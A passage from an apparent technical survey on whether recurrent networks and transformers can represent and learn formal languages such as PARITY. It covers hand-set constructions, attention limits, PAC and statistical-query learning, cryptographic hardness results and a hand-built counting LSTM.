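Roughly, the first inequality ensures that the small errors combined cannot turn on a unit that should be off. The second ensures that the one active unit is still strong enough to turn on its successor. A similar inequality covers the answer unit. For n = 1, the first curve has three crossings if H is above 4, but the second requires an H of about 6. For n = 100, the first curve requires the larger H, about 17.

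That figure assumes that some symbol takes every state to the same state, which is rare. Omlin and Giles therefore also proved a version that replaces n in the two curves with D, the largest number of states that lead to any one state on the same symbol. They tested a network encoding a random 100-state automaton on 1,000 random strings of 1,000 symbols each, and it made no errors once H was above 6.3. In a companion paper, *Stable Encoding of Large Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks* (1996), they encoded random automata with 10, 100 and 1,000 states and found that the required H hardly changed. They also constructed extreme automata for which the required H does grow with the number of states.

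For an automaton with n states and m symbols, this network has n + 1 units and at most 3mn nonzero weights, not counting biases. With 100 states and two symbols, it has 101 units and at most 600 such weights, whereas Minsky's network would have 200 units.

These proofs are much stronger than the approximation theorems of the previous section, because one finite setting of the weights is right on strings of every length. It also tolerates small errors, because each step pulls the values back towards their crossings. But this pull makes training harder. Near the steady state of the PARITY network with H = 7.18, each symbol shrinks a small change in a unit to less than a third of its size. The error signal that training sends back through the string shrinks at the same rate, so less than a billionth of it is left after 20 symbols. Carrasco and colleagues looked for the smallest workable H partly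 for this reason.

*On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth* (2023) describes recurrent networks with weights set by hand to run automata. Further training of these networks usually stopped at once, so the researchers first added random noise to the weights. Hand-set weights can still be a useful starting point. Omlin and Giles report from earlier work that networks learned faster when some of the automaton's rules were built in before training, and that the time saved was roughly proportional to the number of rules.

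A randomly initialised network may not learn such weights through training. Svete and Cotterell think trained language models are unlikely to learn Minsky's mechanism, because these models tend to spread information over many units instead of giving each state its own unit.

### Hahn's limits on attention

A transformer has no state to update, so Minsky's construction does not apply to it. In 2020 Michael Hahn proved two results about what attention can do. The first, as Kozachinskiy and colleagues recount, is that no transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute PARITY using hard attention, in which each position copies from the single position with the highest score.

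The proof uses random restrictions, a technique from circuit theory. Fixing many of the input bits at random makes a sufficiently simple function ignore some of the bits that remain free. PARITY still depends on every free bit, because flipping any one of them changes the answer, however many bits are fixed. In 2022 Hao, Angluin and Frank strengthened the result by showing that everything these transformers compute lies in AC⁰, the class of problems solvable by constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates. PARITY is known to lie outside AC⁰.

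Hahn also proved that under soft attention, changing one symbol in a string of length n can move the output by at most O(1/n). The network may still classify every string correctly, giving strings in the language a probability above ½ and all others a probability below it. But the probabilities must approach ½ as strings get longer, so the cross-entropy per string approaches 0.69, the same as for guessing.

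### Chiang and Cholak's transformer

Chiang and Cholak showed that such a barely correct transformer exists for PARITY. It has two layers with two attention heads each, and a vector of nine numbers at every position. A marker precedes the string at position 0, and the network gives its answer there. Below, n is the length of the string including the marker, k is the number of 1s, and i is a position.

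| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | whether the symbol is a 0, a 1 or the marker |
| 4 | i/n |
| 5 | 1 at even positions, −1 at odd positions |
| 6 | k/n |
| 7 | 1/n |
| 8 | 1/n at position k, 0 elsewhere |
| 9 | the result s, at the marker |

The embedding supplies the first five entries and the layers compute the rest. The construction checks whether position k is an odd position, which entry 5 already records, instead of checking whether the number k is odd.

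Take the nine-bit string 101100000, so that n = 10 and k = 3.

1. **Average the 1s.** A head in the first layer has all its query and key weights set to zero, so it gives every position the same attention weight, 0.1. Averaging entry 2 gives k/n = 0.3. Averaging entry 3 gives 1/n = 0.1, because there is one marker.
2. **Mark position k.** Three ReLU units in the first feed-forward network compute max(0, k − i − 1)/n, max(0, k − i)/n and max(0, k − i + 1)/n. The next layer of weights adds the first and last of these and subtracts the middle one twice. At position 3 this gives 0 − 0 + 0.1 = 0.1. At position 2 it gives 0 − 0.2 + 0.2 = 0, and it is 0 at all other positions as well.
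3. **Compare odd and even positions.** In the second layer, one head gives odd positions a score of c and even positions a score of −c, where c is any positive number. The other head does the reverse. With c = 1, each head puts a weight of 0.176 on each of its five preferred positions and 0.024 on each of the other five. Position 3 is odd, so the odd head reads 0.1 × 0.176 = 0.0176 from the mark and the even head reads 0.1 × 0.024 = 0.0024.
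4. **Read the sign.** The output is the difference, s = 0.0152. It is positive, so the count is odd.

For even n, the result is always

s = ±2 tanh(c)/n²

with a plus sign if k is odd and a minus sign if it is even. The formula is more complicated for odd n, but the sign is still right. Applying the logistic function to 0.0152 gives a probability of 0.504, so the network is right by a hair. With four 1s instead of three, it would be 0.496. For a string of 999 bits, the margin is only about four parts in ten million.

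A larger c hardly helps, because tanh(c) never exceeds 1. Multiplying the output by a constant doesn't solve the problem either, because s shrinks with n² and any fixed factor is eventually too small. Even so, Chiang and Cholak's implementation of the network was right on all test strings, with lengths drawn from 1 to 1,000.

The construction also relies on its positional encoding. Entry 4 depends on the length of the whole string, and entry 5 alternates at exactly the rate that PARITY requires. Chiang and Cholak describe entry 4 as nonstandard but easy to compute, and entry 5 as close to the cosine waves that many transformers use.

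### Restoring confidence with layer normalisation

Layer normalisation can make the network's answer as confident as one likes. Chiang and Cholak store every number x together with −x, so the mean is always zero and subtracting it changes nothing. The division that follows rescales the vectors without changing the network's decisions.

Another layer then sets all entries to zero except s and −s. The vector, made up of nine entries and their nine negatives, is now (s, −s, 0, …, 0), and its variance is s²/9. If ε is zero, normalisation divides by |s|/3, which gives (3, −3, 0, …, 0) if s was positive and (−3, 3, 0, …, 0) if it was negative, so only the sign of s remains. Multiplying the first entry by 2 and applying the logistic function gives a probability of 0.998 for a string with an odd count, regardless of its length.

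If ε were 0.00001, the value Chiang and Cholak used in training, this last normalisation would turn s = 0.0152 into about 2.5 and the s for a 999-bit string into about 0.0005. The network would again be close to guessing on long strings, as Hahn's lemma implies.

### Training the same architecture on PARITY

The transformers that Chiang and Cholak tried and failed to train on PARITY had the same layers, heads and positional encodings as the hand-set network, so training did not have to discover the alternating pattern that holds the answer. Their vectors had 16 entries. The hand-set network uses 18, counting negatives, but its flag for a 0 is unnecessary, and 16 are enough without it. So suitable weights existed within the trained architecture. Plain feedforward networks do not seem to have this difficulty at a fixed length. Chiang and Cholak note that Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams trained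 one on PARITY from random weights in 1986.

To see why their own solution would be hard to find, they varied only the weight that computes k/n, whose correct value is 1. As this weight moves away from 1, the error rises and falls so quickly that gradient descent would have difficulty returning it to 1 even after a small displacement.

The swings come from how the network marks position k. If the weight is 1.001 and the string has 500 ones, the network computes 500.5/n instead of 500/n, and the ReLU units split the mark evenly between positions 500 and 501. One position is even and the other odd, so the two heads cancel out. At 1.002, the mark is entirely on position 501 and the answer is wrong. At 1.004, it is entirely on position 502 and the answer is right again. These bands get narrower as the string gets longer. This explains why this particular solution is hard to reach, but it does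 not fully explain why training failed, because other solutions may be easier to reach.

Chiang and Cholak conclude that whether a network can recognise a language, whether it can do so with low error, and whether it can learn to are separate questions. Without normalisation, their PARITY network recognises the language, but with high error. With normalisation and ε = 0, its error is also low, but training does not find the weights.

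### FIRST and longer strings

Their other test language, FIRST, contains all bit strings that start with a 1. Hahn's lemma applies here too, because the answer depends on a single symbol. A network that recognizes FIRST is also easy to construct: the positional encoding flags position 1, and the marker attends more strongly to that position.

Transformers learned FIRST easily but did not generalise well to longer strings. Chiang and Cholak trained them on strings with n up to 10, 30, 100 or 300 and tested them at n = 1,000. None was perfect, and those trained on the shortest strings did little better than guessing.

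They explain this with a simple one-layer network for FIRST. Suppose the marker gives position 1 a score of c and all other positions a score of 0. After the softmax, position 1 has eᶜ times as much weight as any other position. In the exact construction, the other positions contribute nothing because their values are exactly zero. A trained network rarely has exact zeros, so in this version every position contributes a little. Up to a positive factor, the output is then

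(eᶜ − 1)([w₁ = 1] − ½) + (k − n/2)

where [w₁ = 1] is 1 if the string starts with a 1 and 0 otherwise. The network is right on all strings if c > log(n − 1). If training stops at eᶜ = 20, that is more than enough for n = 10. At n = 1,000, a string that starts with a 1 gets 9.5 from its first bit. If it has 480 ones in total, which is not unusual for a random string, the other term is −20 and the network rejects it.

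Multiplying all attention scores by log n fixes this. The first position's relative weight is then nᶜ instead of eᶜ, so it grows with string length. With c = 1, the network above gives the correct answer at every length. Transformers trained with this change reached perfect accuracy on strings of length 1,000 for all four training lengths, averaged over 20 runs.

Chiang and Cholak also tested scaling on English-to-Vietnamese translation, training models on sentences of at most 20 tokens and testing them on longer ones. Scaling raised the BLEU score, a measure of overlap with human translations, from 11.4 to 12.4, but made no significant difference when the training and test sentences had similar lengths. These results are about focusing on one position, and Chiang and Cholak do not report that scaling made PARITY learnable.

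### The smallest transformers for PARITY

Chiang and Cholak's network left open whether one layer is enough for PARITY. Kozachinskiy and colleagues proved that it is not, using average sensitivity, the average number of input bits that change a function's output when flipped one at a time. The average sensitivity of PARITY on n bits is n, the largest possible value. The majority function, which is 1 if more than half the bits are 1, is sensitive only on strings close to a tie, so its average sensitivity on 10,000 bits is about 80.

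The argument has three main steps.

1. In a one-layer transformer, each input bit contributes its own separate term to the weighted average at the last position. Every number that a head produces there is therefore a ratio of two linear functions of the bits.
2. What follows (the ReLU units and the choice of the most probable output) has a fixed size. The answer therefore depends only on the signs of a fixed number of polynomials in the bits, and neither their number nor their degree grows with n.
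3. A 2014 theorem by Daniel Kane limits the average sensitivity of such sign tests to about √n, times a power of log n.

PARITY has average sensitivity n, which grows faster than this limit. So no one-layer transformer computes PARITY at all lengths, even if the positional encoding depends arbitrarily on n and the arithmetic is exact. The limit is nearly tight, because one layer can compute majority, whose average sensitivity grows like √n.

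Two layers are therefore the minimum, but the known two-layer networks have features that models in practice lack. Chiang and Cholak's positional encoding depends on n. Yang and colleagues' 2025 network needs no positional encoding apart from a marker at the start, but it uses hard attention and layer normalisation with ε = 0. Kozachinskiy and Steifer also removed the dependence on n in 2025, using three layers, but their network does not work with a causal mask. The four-layer network of Kozachinskiy and colleagues has none of these limitations.

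| Construction | Layers | Attention | Impractical features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chiang and Cholak | 2 | soft | positional encoding depends on n |
| Yang and colleagues | 2 | hard | normalisation with ε = 0 |
| Kozachinskiy and Steifer | 3 | soft | no causal mask; no limit given on the size of the positional encoding |
| Kozachinskiy and colleagues | 4 | soft | positional encoding grows like a power of i |

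Like Chiang and Cholak's network, the four-layer network finds position k and determines whether k is even or odd. Its first layer splits the string into a fixed number of parts, each with few 1s relative to n. The second layer encodes each part's count of 1s as a number between 5 and 10. The third layer uses this number as an exponent in a weighted average of i¹⁰, which magnifies small differences between counts. In the fourth layer, the attention score at position k exceeds all others by an amount that grows at least as fast as n⁶, so nearly all the attention falls on that position. The last feed-forward network combines the parities of the parts.

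Unlike Chiang and Cholak's network, this one does not become less confident on long strings. It can avoid the limit in Hahn's lemma because the lemma assumes that position vectors stay bounded, and this network's position vectors grow without bound.

Kozachinskiy and colleagues argue that their network could run on inputs of practical length because the growth is only polynomial, but it still needs considerable precision. When k is proportional to n, the proof has scores of order n⁹ that must differ by n⁶, ignoring constants. At n = 1,000, the arithmetic would have to resolve about one part in a billion, which 64-bit numbers can do but ordinary 32-bit numbers cannot. The paper proves that these weights exist and reports no attempt to train a network towards them.

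## What "learnable" means, and limits that hold for every training method

When training fails, as Chiang and Cholak's did on PARITY, the cause may be the particular method or a difficulty that no method can avoid. Learning theory can distinguish these cases, but it has several definitions of learning, and a function that is learnable under one may not be under another. To compare the definitions, suppose a learner has to find out which strings of 0s and 1s an automaton accepts. The learner knows that the automaton has s states but not which automaton it is.

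### Five definitions and one unknown automaton

The least demanding definition is identification in the limit, which E. Mark Gold introduced in 1967. The learner receives an endless sequence of accepted strings, in which every accepted string eventually appears, and guesses an automaton after each one. It succeeds if, from some point on, its guess is correct and never changes.

*Expressivity and Learnability of Sequence Models* (Bhattamishra, 2026) recounts Gold's proof that no learner can do this for all regular languages, the languages that finite automata recognise. Suppose the target accepts only strings of 1s and the learner guesses that it accepts everything. Every further example fits the guess, so the learner never has a reason to correct it. A learner that guesses only the strings seen so far also fails, because it must change its guess whenever a longer string of 1s appears. Knowing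 s removes the problem, because only finitely many automata have at most s states, so the learner can always name one that fits the examples and accepts as little as possible. But the definition sets no time limit, and for s = 100 there are about 10⁴³⁰ ways to fill in the automaton's table.

Leslie Valiant's 1984 definition, probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, limits the learner's running time. *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (Kearns and Valiant, 1994) uses roughly the following form of it. The learner receives random strings from some distribution D, each with the correct answer. For every automaton, every D and every ε and δ between 0 and 1, it must, with probability at least 1 − δ, return a rule whose error rate on D is below ε. Its running time may grow only polynomially in s, the string length, 1/ε and 1/δ. The rule can take any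 form that a computer can evaluate quickly, including a neural network. Weak learning requires only an error rate slightly below one half.

Examples are not the bottleneck here. A standard bound shows that any s-state automaton that fits m random examples is good enough if

m ≥ (ln(2ˢ s²ˢ) + ln(1/δ)) / ε

For s = 100 and ε = δ = 0.01, that is about 100,000 strings. The hard part is finding an automaton that fits them. The guarantee covers only new strings drawn from D, so it doesn't apply to strings of 80 symbols if the PAC learner was trained on strings of up to 40.

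In Dana Angluin's L* algorithm (1987), the learner can ask a teacher whether a given string is in the language (a membership query) or propose an automaton (an equivalence query). The teacher either confirms the proposed automaton or returns a string on which it is wrong. L* keeps a list of access strings, each leading to a different state, and a list of test endings that tell those states apart.

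For the language of strings whose number of 1s is divisible by three, the learner starts with the empty string as both its only access string and its only test ending.

1. It asks about the empty string (yes), 0 (yes) and 1 (no). The string 1 must lead to a new state, so it becomes an access string.
2. It asks about 10 and 11 (both no). Both look like 1, so the learner proposes a two-state automaton that accepts exactly the strings without 1s.
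3. The teacher returns 111 as a counterexample. Adding a 1 to the string 11 gives an accepted string, but adding a 1 to the string 1 does not, so 1 and 11 lead to different states. The learner adds 11 to its access strings and 1 to its test endings, and its next automaton is correct.

Each counterexample adds at least one state and the list never exceeds s states, so the learner needs at most s − 1 counterexamples. If no teacher can check proposals, the learner can test them on random strings, which gives a PAC guarantee. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, also studied other questions a learner can ask, such as whether its guess is a subset of the target.

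In statistical-query learning, which Michael Kearns introduced, the learner chooses a function of a string and its label and receives the average of that function over D, to within a tolerance τ. It does not see individual examples. Gradient descent is similar because the slope for each weight is an average over examples.

The most specific definition of "learnable" concerns gradient descent on a particular architecture. A claim of this kind has to specify the architecture, the distribution of starting weights, the objective, the data, the step size and the number of steps. It can be about a single known function, which is trivial to learn under the other definitions because the learner can ignore its examples and return that function.

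| Definition | What the learner gets | Can it learn every s-state automaton? |
|---|---|---|
| Identification in the limit | accepted strings, unlimited time | yes, if it knows s |
| PAC learning | random labelled strings, polynomial time | no, if inverting RSA is hard |
| Membership and equivalence queries | answers about strings it chooses, and counterexamples | yes, in polynomial time |
| Statistical queries | approximate averages | no, without any unproven assumption |
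| Gradient descent on a named architecture | slopes of the objective | no, if inverting RSA is hard; single automata vary |

### A learner for small automata would break RSA

The PAC row of the table is based on Kearns and Valiant's theorem, which uses public-key encryption. In RSA, the owner of a key picks two primes p and q and publishes their product N and an exponent e. Anyone can encrypt a number x by computing xᵉ mod N, the remainder after dividing xᵉ by N. Decrypting means raising the result to a private exponent d, again mod N, and d is easy to compute from p and q.

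Kearns and Valiant turned this into a learning problem. Each example contains an encrypted number and the public key, and its label is the last bit of the original number. The learner can generate any number of examples, because encryption needs only the public key. By a 1988 theorem of Alexi and colleagues, a learner that predicts the last bit for new encrypted numbers slightly better than chance can be used to recover the original numbers, so a weak learner for this problem would break RSA.

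The function to learn is nevertheless simple for someone who has the private key. Take N = 33, from the primes 3 and 11, with e = 3 and d = 7. The number 5 encrypts to 26, since 5³ = 125 leaves remainder 26 when divided by 33. To simplify decryption further, each example lists the encrypted number raised to the powers 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, modulo N. For 26 the first three are 26, 16 and 25. Because 7 = 1 + 2 + 4, the key's owner multiplies these three modulo 33 and gets 5, which is odd, so the label is 1. The listed powers don't help an attacker, because anyone can compute them from the encrypted number.

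Small Boolean formulas can do this multiplication, and Pitt and Warmuth had already shown that a learner for small automata would yield a learner for Boolean formulas. An automaton reads its input only once, so the translation repeats the input many times, which lets the automaton look up each bit when the formula uses it.

The theorem applies to every learner, whatever form its output takes. Gold showed in 1978 that finding the smallest automaton consistent with given examples is NP-complete, but that result limits only learners that must output a small automaton, which a neural network need not do.

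With this theorem, the argument about training runs as follows.

1. For every automaton with s states, some recurrent network of size polynomial in s computes the same answers. Minsky's construction proves this.
2. If inverting RSA is hard, no polynomial-time method learns every small automaton from random examples, even weakly.
3. Training a network of polynomial size for polynomially many steps, with numbers of polynomial length, is a polynomial-time method.
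4. Therefore no such training method learns everything that small recurrent networks can express.

The expressivity theorem serves here as a premise of a negative conclusion. A network that could represent fewer automata might escape the argument.

The argument does not apply to any fixed, small automaton, because it concerns automata whose number of states grows polynomially with the string length. PARITY, for example, needs only a two-state automaton over bits. There are only 64 ways to fill in the table of such an automaton, and a program can try them all, so no cryptographic argument could show that PARITY is hard to learn. The hard automata are also far larger than any in the experiments so far. With 1,024-bit primes, the size used for 2,048-bit RSA keys, a single example has about 4.2 million bits before the translation repeats it.

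A similar limit applies to transformers. Kearns and Valiant also proved their result for constant-depth threshold circuits. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) reports that a constant-depth transformer can compute any function these circuits can when its input includes a suitable instruction string. An efficient general method for finding these strings from examples would therefore also break RSA.

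The distribution in Kearns and Valiant's proof is artificial, since almost all strings have probability zero. However, *On the Hardness of Learning Regular Expressions* (Attias, Reyzin and colleagues, 2025) proves that regular expressions, a compact notation for regular languages, are hard to learn even from uniformly random bit strings. This result does not carry over directly to automata, because a short expression can correspond to an exponentially larger automaton.

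### The cryptographic assumptions in December 2026

Kearns and Valiant's theorem assumes that at least one of three problems is hard: inverting RSA, factoring Blum integers, or recognising quadratic residues. A Blum integer is a product of two primes that both leave remainder 3 when divided by 4, such as 33. A quadratic residue is a number that is a square modulo N. A fast factoring algorithm would make all three problems easy. Shor's algorithm would factor quickly on a large quantum computer, so the theorem does not limit learners that have one.

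The assumptions for ordinary computers have become less secure. Anthropic and OpenAI reported in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026) that unreleased models from both companies had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms, and *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they will not publish their methods. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the weaknesses affect any of the three problems.

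The theorem assumes that no method can break RSA in polynomial time as keys grow. An attack could make today's keys unsafe and still take longer than polynomial time, so it would not necessarily undermine the theorem. A polynomial-time attack would remove the evidence that automata are hard to learn, but it would not provide a way to learn them.

Kearns and Valiant also showed that their argument works for any public-key system that a small automaton, or another simple device, can decrypt with the private key. Some lattice-based systems, which rest on different mathematics, decrypt by taking a weighted sum modulo a fairly small number and rounding it, which an automaton can do by keeping a running total. According to Anthropic, the new weaknesses do not affect the American post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics from the systems they replace.

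### Parities over an unknown subset of bits

Parity functions give a limit on gradient methods that does not depend on cryptographic assumptions. Such a function labels each string of n bits by whether it has an odd number of 1s in a secret subset S of the positions. For any S, an automaton with at most 2n + 2 states can compute the label by tracking its position in the string and one parity bit.

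A PAC learner finds S easily. Each example is an equation modulo 2. For n = 3, the examples 110 → 1, 011 → 1 and 111 → 0 give

s₁ + s₂ = 1,  s₂ + s₃ = 1,  s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0  (mod 2)

where sᵢ is 1 if position i belongs to S. The only solution is s₁ = s₃ = 1 and s₂ = 0. In general, slightly more than n random examples are usually enough, and Gaussian elimination solves the equations quickly.

Averages, by contrast, give almost no information about S. Let the label be y = χ_S(x), which is 1 for an even count and −1 for an odd one. For uniformly random strings, the 2ⁿ functions χ_S are exactly uncorrelated, because the product of any two different functions is the parity of the positions that belong to only one of their subsets, and this parity is 1 as often as it is −1.

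1. Any query φ(x, y) with values between −1 and 1 splits into a(x) + y·b(x), where b also lies between −1 and 1.
2. Its average is E[a] + E[b·χ_S], and only the second term depends on S.
3. Because the functions χ_S are uncorrelated and have size 1, the squares of E[b·χ_S], summed over all 2ⁿ subsets, come to at most 1.
4. So at most 1/τ² subsets can have a correlation larger than τ. For all the others, E[a] is a valid answer to the query, whichever of them is the secret.

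Each query therefore rules out at most 1/τ² subsets. With n = 100 and τ = 10⁻⁶, a query rules out at most 10¹² of about 10³⁰ subsets, so a learner may need about 10¹⁸ queries.

The signal is tiny for gradient descent too. The typical size of E[b·χ_S] is at most 2^(−n/2), or about 0.001 for n = 20 and 10⁻¹⁵ for n = 100. Averaging over a million examples leaves random noise of about 0.001. At 20 bits the signal is about as large as the noise, and at 100 bits it is a trillion times smaller.

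*Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) proves directly that gradient descent with a small amount of noise cannot learn these parities in polynomially many steps. The proof relies on their low cross-predictability, which means that two randomly chosen targets are, on average, almost uncorrelated. Bhattamishra found a similar pattern in transformers trained to infer a Boolean function from labelled examples in their input. The transformers nearly matched the best possible learners on several simple classes of functions but performed close to chance on parities.

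The result depends on noise and limited precision. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) points out that the bound does not directly apply to ordinary gradient descent, because its proof allows an adversary to choose the errors in the averages. The paper also notes earlier work in which stochastic gradient descent learns any parity, on a contrived network whose starting weights make it carry out Gaussian elimination.

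### PARITY over all bits is one known function

The counting argument shows that for any method of this kind, some secret subset is hard to learn. It does not apply to PARITY over all bits, which has no secret subset. A training method could start from Chiang and Cholak's weights, which compute this function before any training.

In 2022 Abbe and Boix-Adsera used a symmetry argument to prove that a single fixed subset of, for example, half the bits is hard to learn for training methods that treat all input positions alike. Such a method does equally well on every subset of a given size. There are about 10²⁹ subsets of 50 bits out of 100, too many for it to do well on all of them, so it must do badly on each. The argument doesn't apply to the subset of all 100 bits, because it is the only one of its size.

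Shoshani and Shamir closed this gap for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, trained by gradient descent from Gaussian random weights with a little Gaussian noise added at each step. Such a network can compute PARITY on d bits exactly, with d + 1 hidden units and modest weights. The objective is the negative correlation between the network's output and the right answer, so it is 0 for a useless network and −1 for a perfect one. They proved that, for any fixed large parity, the objective stays exponentially close to 0 unless training takes exponentially many steps.

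The slope for a hidden unit depends on the correlation between its on/off pattern and PARITY. For a unit that gives all bits equal weight, like those in the hand-made network, this correlation shrinks only like 1/√d. For a unit with random weights, the average squared correlation is below 6e^(−d/4), so at 100 bits a typical correlation is at most about one in a hundred thousand. Almost every starting point therefore has nearly zero slope, and the added noise moves the weights at random.

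The theorem's constants are loose. With d + 1 hidden units, noise of standard deviation 0.01 and 1,000 steps, it applies only to strings of about 940 bits or more, whereas training fails in practice on much shorter ones. It also covers only this architecture, this objective and gradients averaged over all strings. Simple recurrent networks and LSTMs learned PARITY in Butoi and colleagues' experiments, probably because they use the same weights at every step, so short strings, on which the signal is strong, train the weights that long strings need. Abbe and Boix-Adsera showed that even a network with one hidden layer can learn parities slightly better than chance if it has a bump-shaped activation function and whole-number starting weights.

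No comparable theorem seems to explain why transformers fail on PARITY. Abbe and colleagues propose a measure for single tasks, the globality degree, which is the smallest number of input tokens that, together with a count of how often each token occurs, reveal something about the answer. They conjecture that standard transformers can efficiently learn to do slightly better than chance on a task if and only if this number stays constant as inputs grow.

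In one of their examples, a graph is either one cycle with 2n vertices or two cycles with n vertices each, and the task is to decide whether two given vertices are connected. Any n − 1 edges look the same in both cases, so the degree is at least n. A transformer with 10 million weights failed to learn the task for n ≥ 7 within 100,000 steps.

For PARITY over all bits, the count of 1s gives the answer, so the globality degree has its lowest possible value. The conjecture therefore predicts that transformers can efficiently learn to do at least slightly better than chance on PARITY. The failed experiments do not refute this, because efficient learning may still take more steps or larger networks than anyone tried. But the globality degree, which explains why subset parities are hard to learn, does not explain why transformers fail on the full parity.

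### Hard cases and typical targets

Hardness theorems of this kind are about learning every function in a class, and most functions that people train networks on may be far easier. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) shows that hard targets need not give the objective many local minima, which are points where every small change makes the error worse although better settings exist elsewhere.

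In a tree tensor network, each node of a tree combines the vectors from its children using a table of weights. With two-entry vectors and an XOR table at each node, such a network computes PARITY. It can also compute the parity of any subset of the inputs, so the statistical-query limit applies. Yet Furman and colleagues gave a computer-checked proof that every local minimum is perfect if the network can represent the target and its weights are the smallest ones that compute the same function.

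Flat regions can slow training. If every weight in the PARITY network is ½, the network gives both answers equal weight on every input. Some path from there leads to lower error, but a change of size r in the weights can lower the error by at most a constant times r^(n/2 + 1). For n = 64 bits and r = 0.1, that is 10⁻³³ times a constant. Furman and colleagues suggest that such flat points may explain why some targets are so hard to learn, and that practical targets have some property that prevents this problem. They do not identify that property. Tree tensor networks are also much simpler than recurrent networks or transformers.

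Direct evidence on typical automata is limited. *What Languages are Easy to Language-Model?* (2024) reports on neural language models trained on text from randomly generated automata that choose each next symbol with fixed probabilities. The researchers did not vary the number of training examples, so the study does not show how many examples learning takes. They also lacked the computing power to tune the training settings for each language or to try larger models, so the results cover only certain training settings.

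Bhattamishra trained transformers on eleven regular languages and used a variant of L* to extract an automaton from each. A modest number of example strings was usually enough to recover the right automaton. The trained transformers were imperfect on some languages, including PARITY and Tomita-5, both of which depend on whether counts are odd or even. The automata for these two languages are tiny, and a learner that could enumerate automata would find them at once. The difficulty for transformers therefore comes from the architecture and its training, not from the kind of target complexity that cryptographic theorems address.

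### What richer supervision changes

The cryptographic limit applies to learning from random strings with yes-or-no labels. Angluin's algorithm avoids it by asking membership and equivalence queries, and it needs both. Suppose the language contains all strings that end in a secret 20-bit code. An automaton with 21 states recognises it, but there are about a million possible codes, and each membership query rules out at most one. An equivalence query can return a counterexample that reveals the code directly.

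Extra labels on random examples may not help. *Hardness of Learning Regular Languages in the Next Symbol Prediction Setting* (Bhattamishra, Blunsom and Kanade, 2025) considers a learner that sees only accepted strings but is also told, after every symbol, whether the string so far is accepted and which next symbols could still lead to acceptance. A language model provides similar information when it rules out some next words. For some classes, the extra labels help a lot. If the rule is "bit 2 is 1 and bit 4 is 0", a single accepted string is enough to learn it, because the labels show which symbols are forbidden at those positions.

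For automata in general, they proved that learning is as hard with the extra labels as without them, which corrects a claim they made in 2023. Their proof adds one bit to the end of each string. The new automaton accepts every string that ends in 1, and accepts a string that ends in 0 only if the old automaton accepted the rest. Before any earlier bit, both symbols can still lead to acceptance, so the extra labels are constant. The only informative label comes just before the last bit, and it equals the old automaton's yes-or-no answer. The result also applies to neural networks.

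It does not settle whether a machine could learn merely to produce new valid strings from accepted ones. *On Computational Hardness of Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (2026) lists this as an open question for regular languages.

Labels that reveal the automaton's state remove the difficulty. If every example shows the state after each symbol, the learner can copy the transitions into a table. It then errs on a new string only if the string uses a transition that never occurred in training or ends in a state where no training string ended. An automaton over bits has 2s transitions and s states, so after m random strings the expected error rate is at most 3s/m. For 100 states and 30,000 strings, that is at most 1 per cent.

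State labels also help learners that work with averages. Suppose each example of a parity over a secret subset includes the running parity after every bit. The running parity changes at position i half the time if i is in the subset and never otherwise. One average per position therefore reveals the subset, so 100 bits take 100 queries instead of about 10¹⁸. This fits Ebrahimi and colleagues' finding that running parities let transformers learn PARITY at lengths where training on final answers alone had failed.

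Chain of thought lets a transformer write such states down, but that alone is not enough for learning. Abbe and colleagues extended a version of their hardness result for the cycle task to transformers that can write intermediate text but are not shown what to write. When the training data contained suitable intermediate steps, transformers learned tasks they otherwise failed to learn.

*When Won't Membership Queries Help?* shows that, under the same three cryptographic assumptions, membership queries do not make Boolean formulas, constant-depth threshold circuits or intersections of several automata efficiently learnable. A single automaton is easier to learn because L* needs only one access string for each state. The intersection of k automata with s states each can need up to sᵏ states, so a short description of the language no longer guarantees a short list of access strings.

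## Whether the training objective favours the hand-set weights

Training can miss the weights constructed in a proof for two reasons. The search may never reach them, for instance because it has to cross a region where the gradient is almost zero. Or other weights may score better on the training objective, in which case even a perfect search would end somewhere else. More runs or a better optimiser can fix the first problem but not the second.

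Once correct weights are known, experiments can test whether a training failure comes from the search or the objective. Researchers can compute the objective for the hand-set network and for trained networks. If the trained networks do worse on the objective, the search has failed. If they do as well or better but still make more mistakes, the objective is at fault. Researchers can also start training from the hand-set weights and see whether it moves away from them.

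### An LSTM set by hand to count

*Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2024) compared a hand-set LSTM with a trained one on a^n b^n. Each network reads a string one symbol at a time and predicts the next symbol. The symbol # marks the start and end of each string. The strings come from a random process that adds another a (and a matching b) with probability 0.7 and stops with probability 0.3, so a perfect network has to reproduce these probabilities as well as predict the right number of b's.

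Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) showed in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* that LSTMs can easily count in their memory cell. Lan and colleagues used this general recipe to build a network with three hidden units and 108 weights, about 80 of which are zero. The nonzero weights outside the output layer all have an absolute value of 127 or 254.

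1. The candidate vector g receives weights of 127 and −127. After tanh, its third entry is 1 on an a and −1 on a b. On the start marker, its first two entries are 1.
2. Biases of 127 keep the forget gate and the input gate so close to 1 that a computer rounds them to 1. The memory cell therefore adds up the candidate vectors without loss. Its entries are 1, 1 and the number of a's minus the number of b's.
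3. The output gate lets through one entry of the cell: the first after the marker, the second after an a and the third after a b.
4. The output layer turns the resulting hidden state into probabilities. After the last b the count is zero, so the hidden state is all zeros, and the network predicts the end.

On the string aabb, the network runs as follows.

| Symbol read | Memory cell | Hidden state | Prediction |
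|---|---|---|---|
| # | (1, 1, 0) | (0.76, 0, 0) | a 0.7, end 0.3 |
| a | (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0.76, 0) | a 0.7, b 0.3 |
| a | (1, 1, 2) | (0, 0.76, 0) | a 0.7, b 0.3 |
| b | (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0.76) | b 1 |
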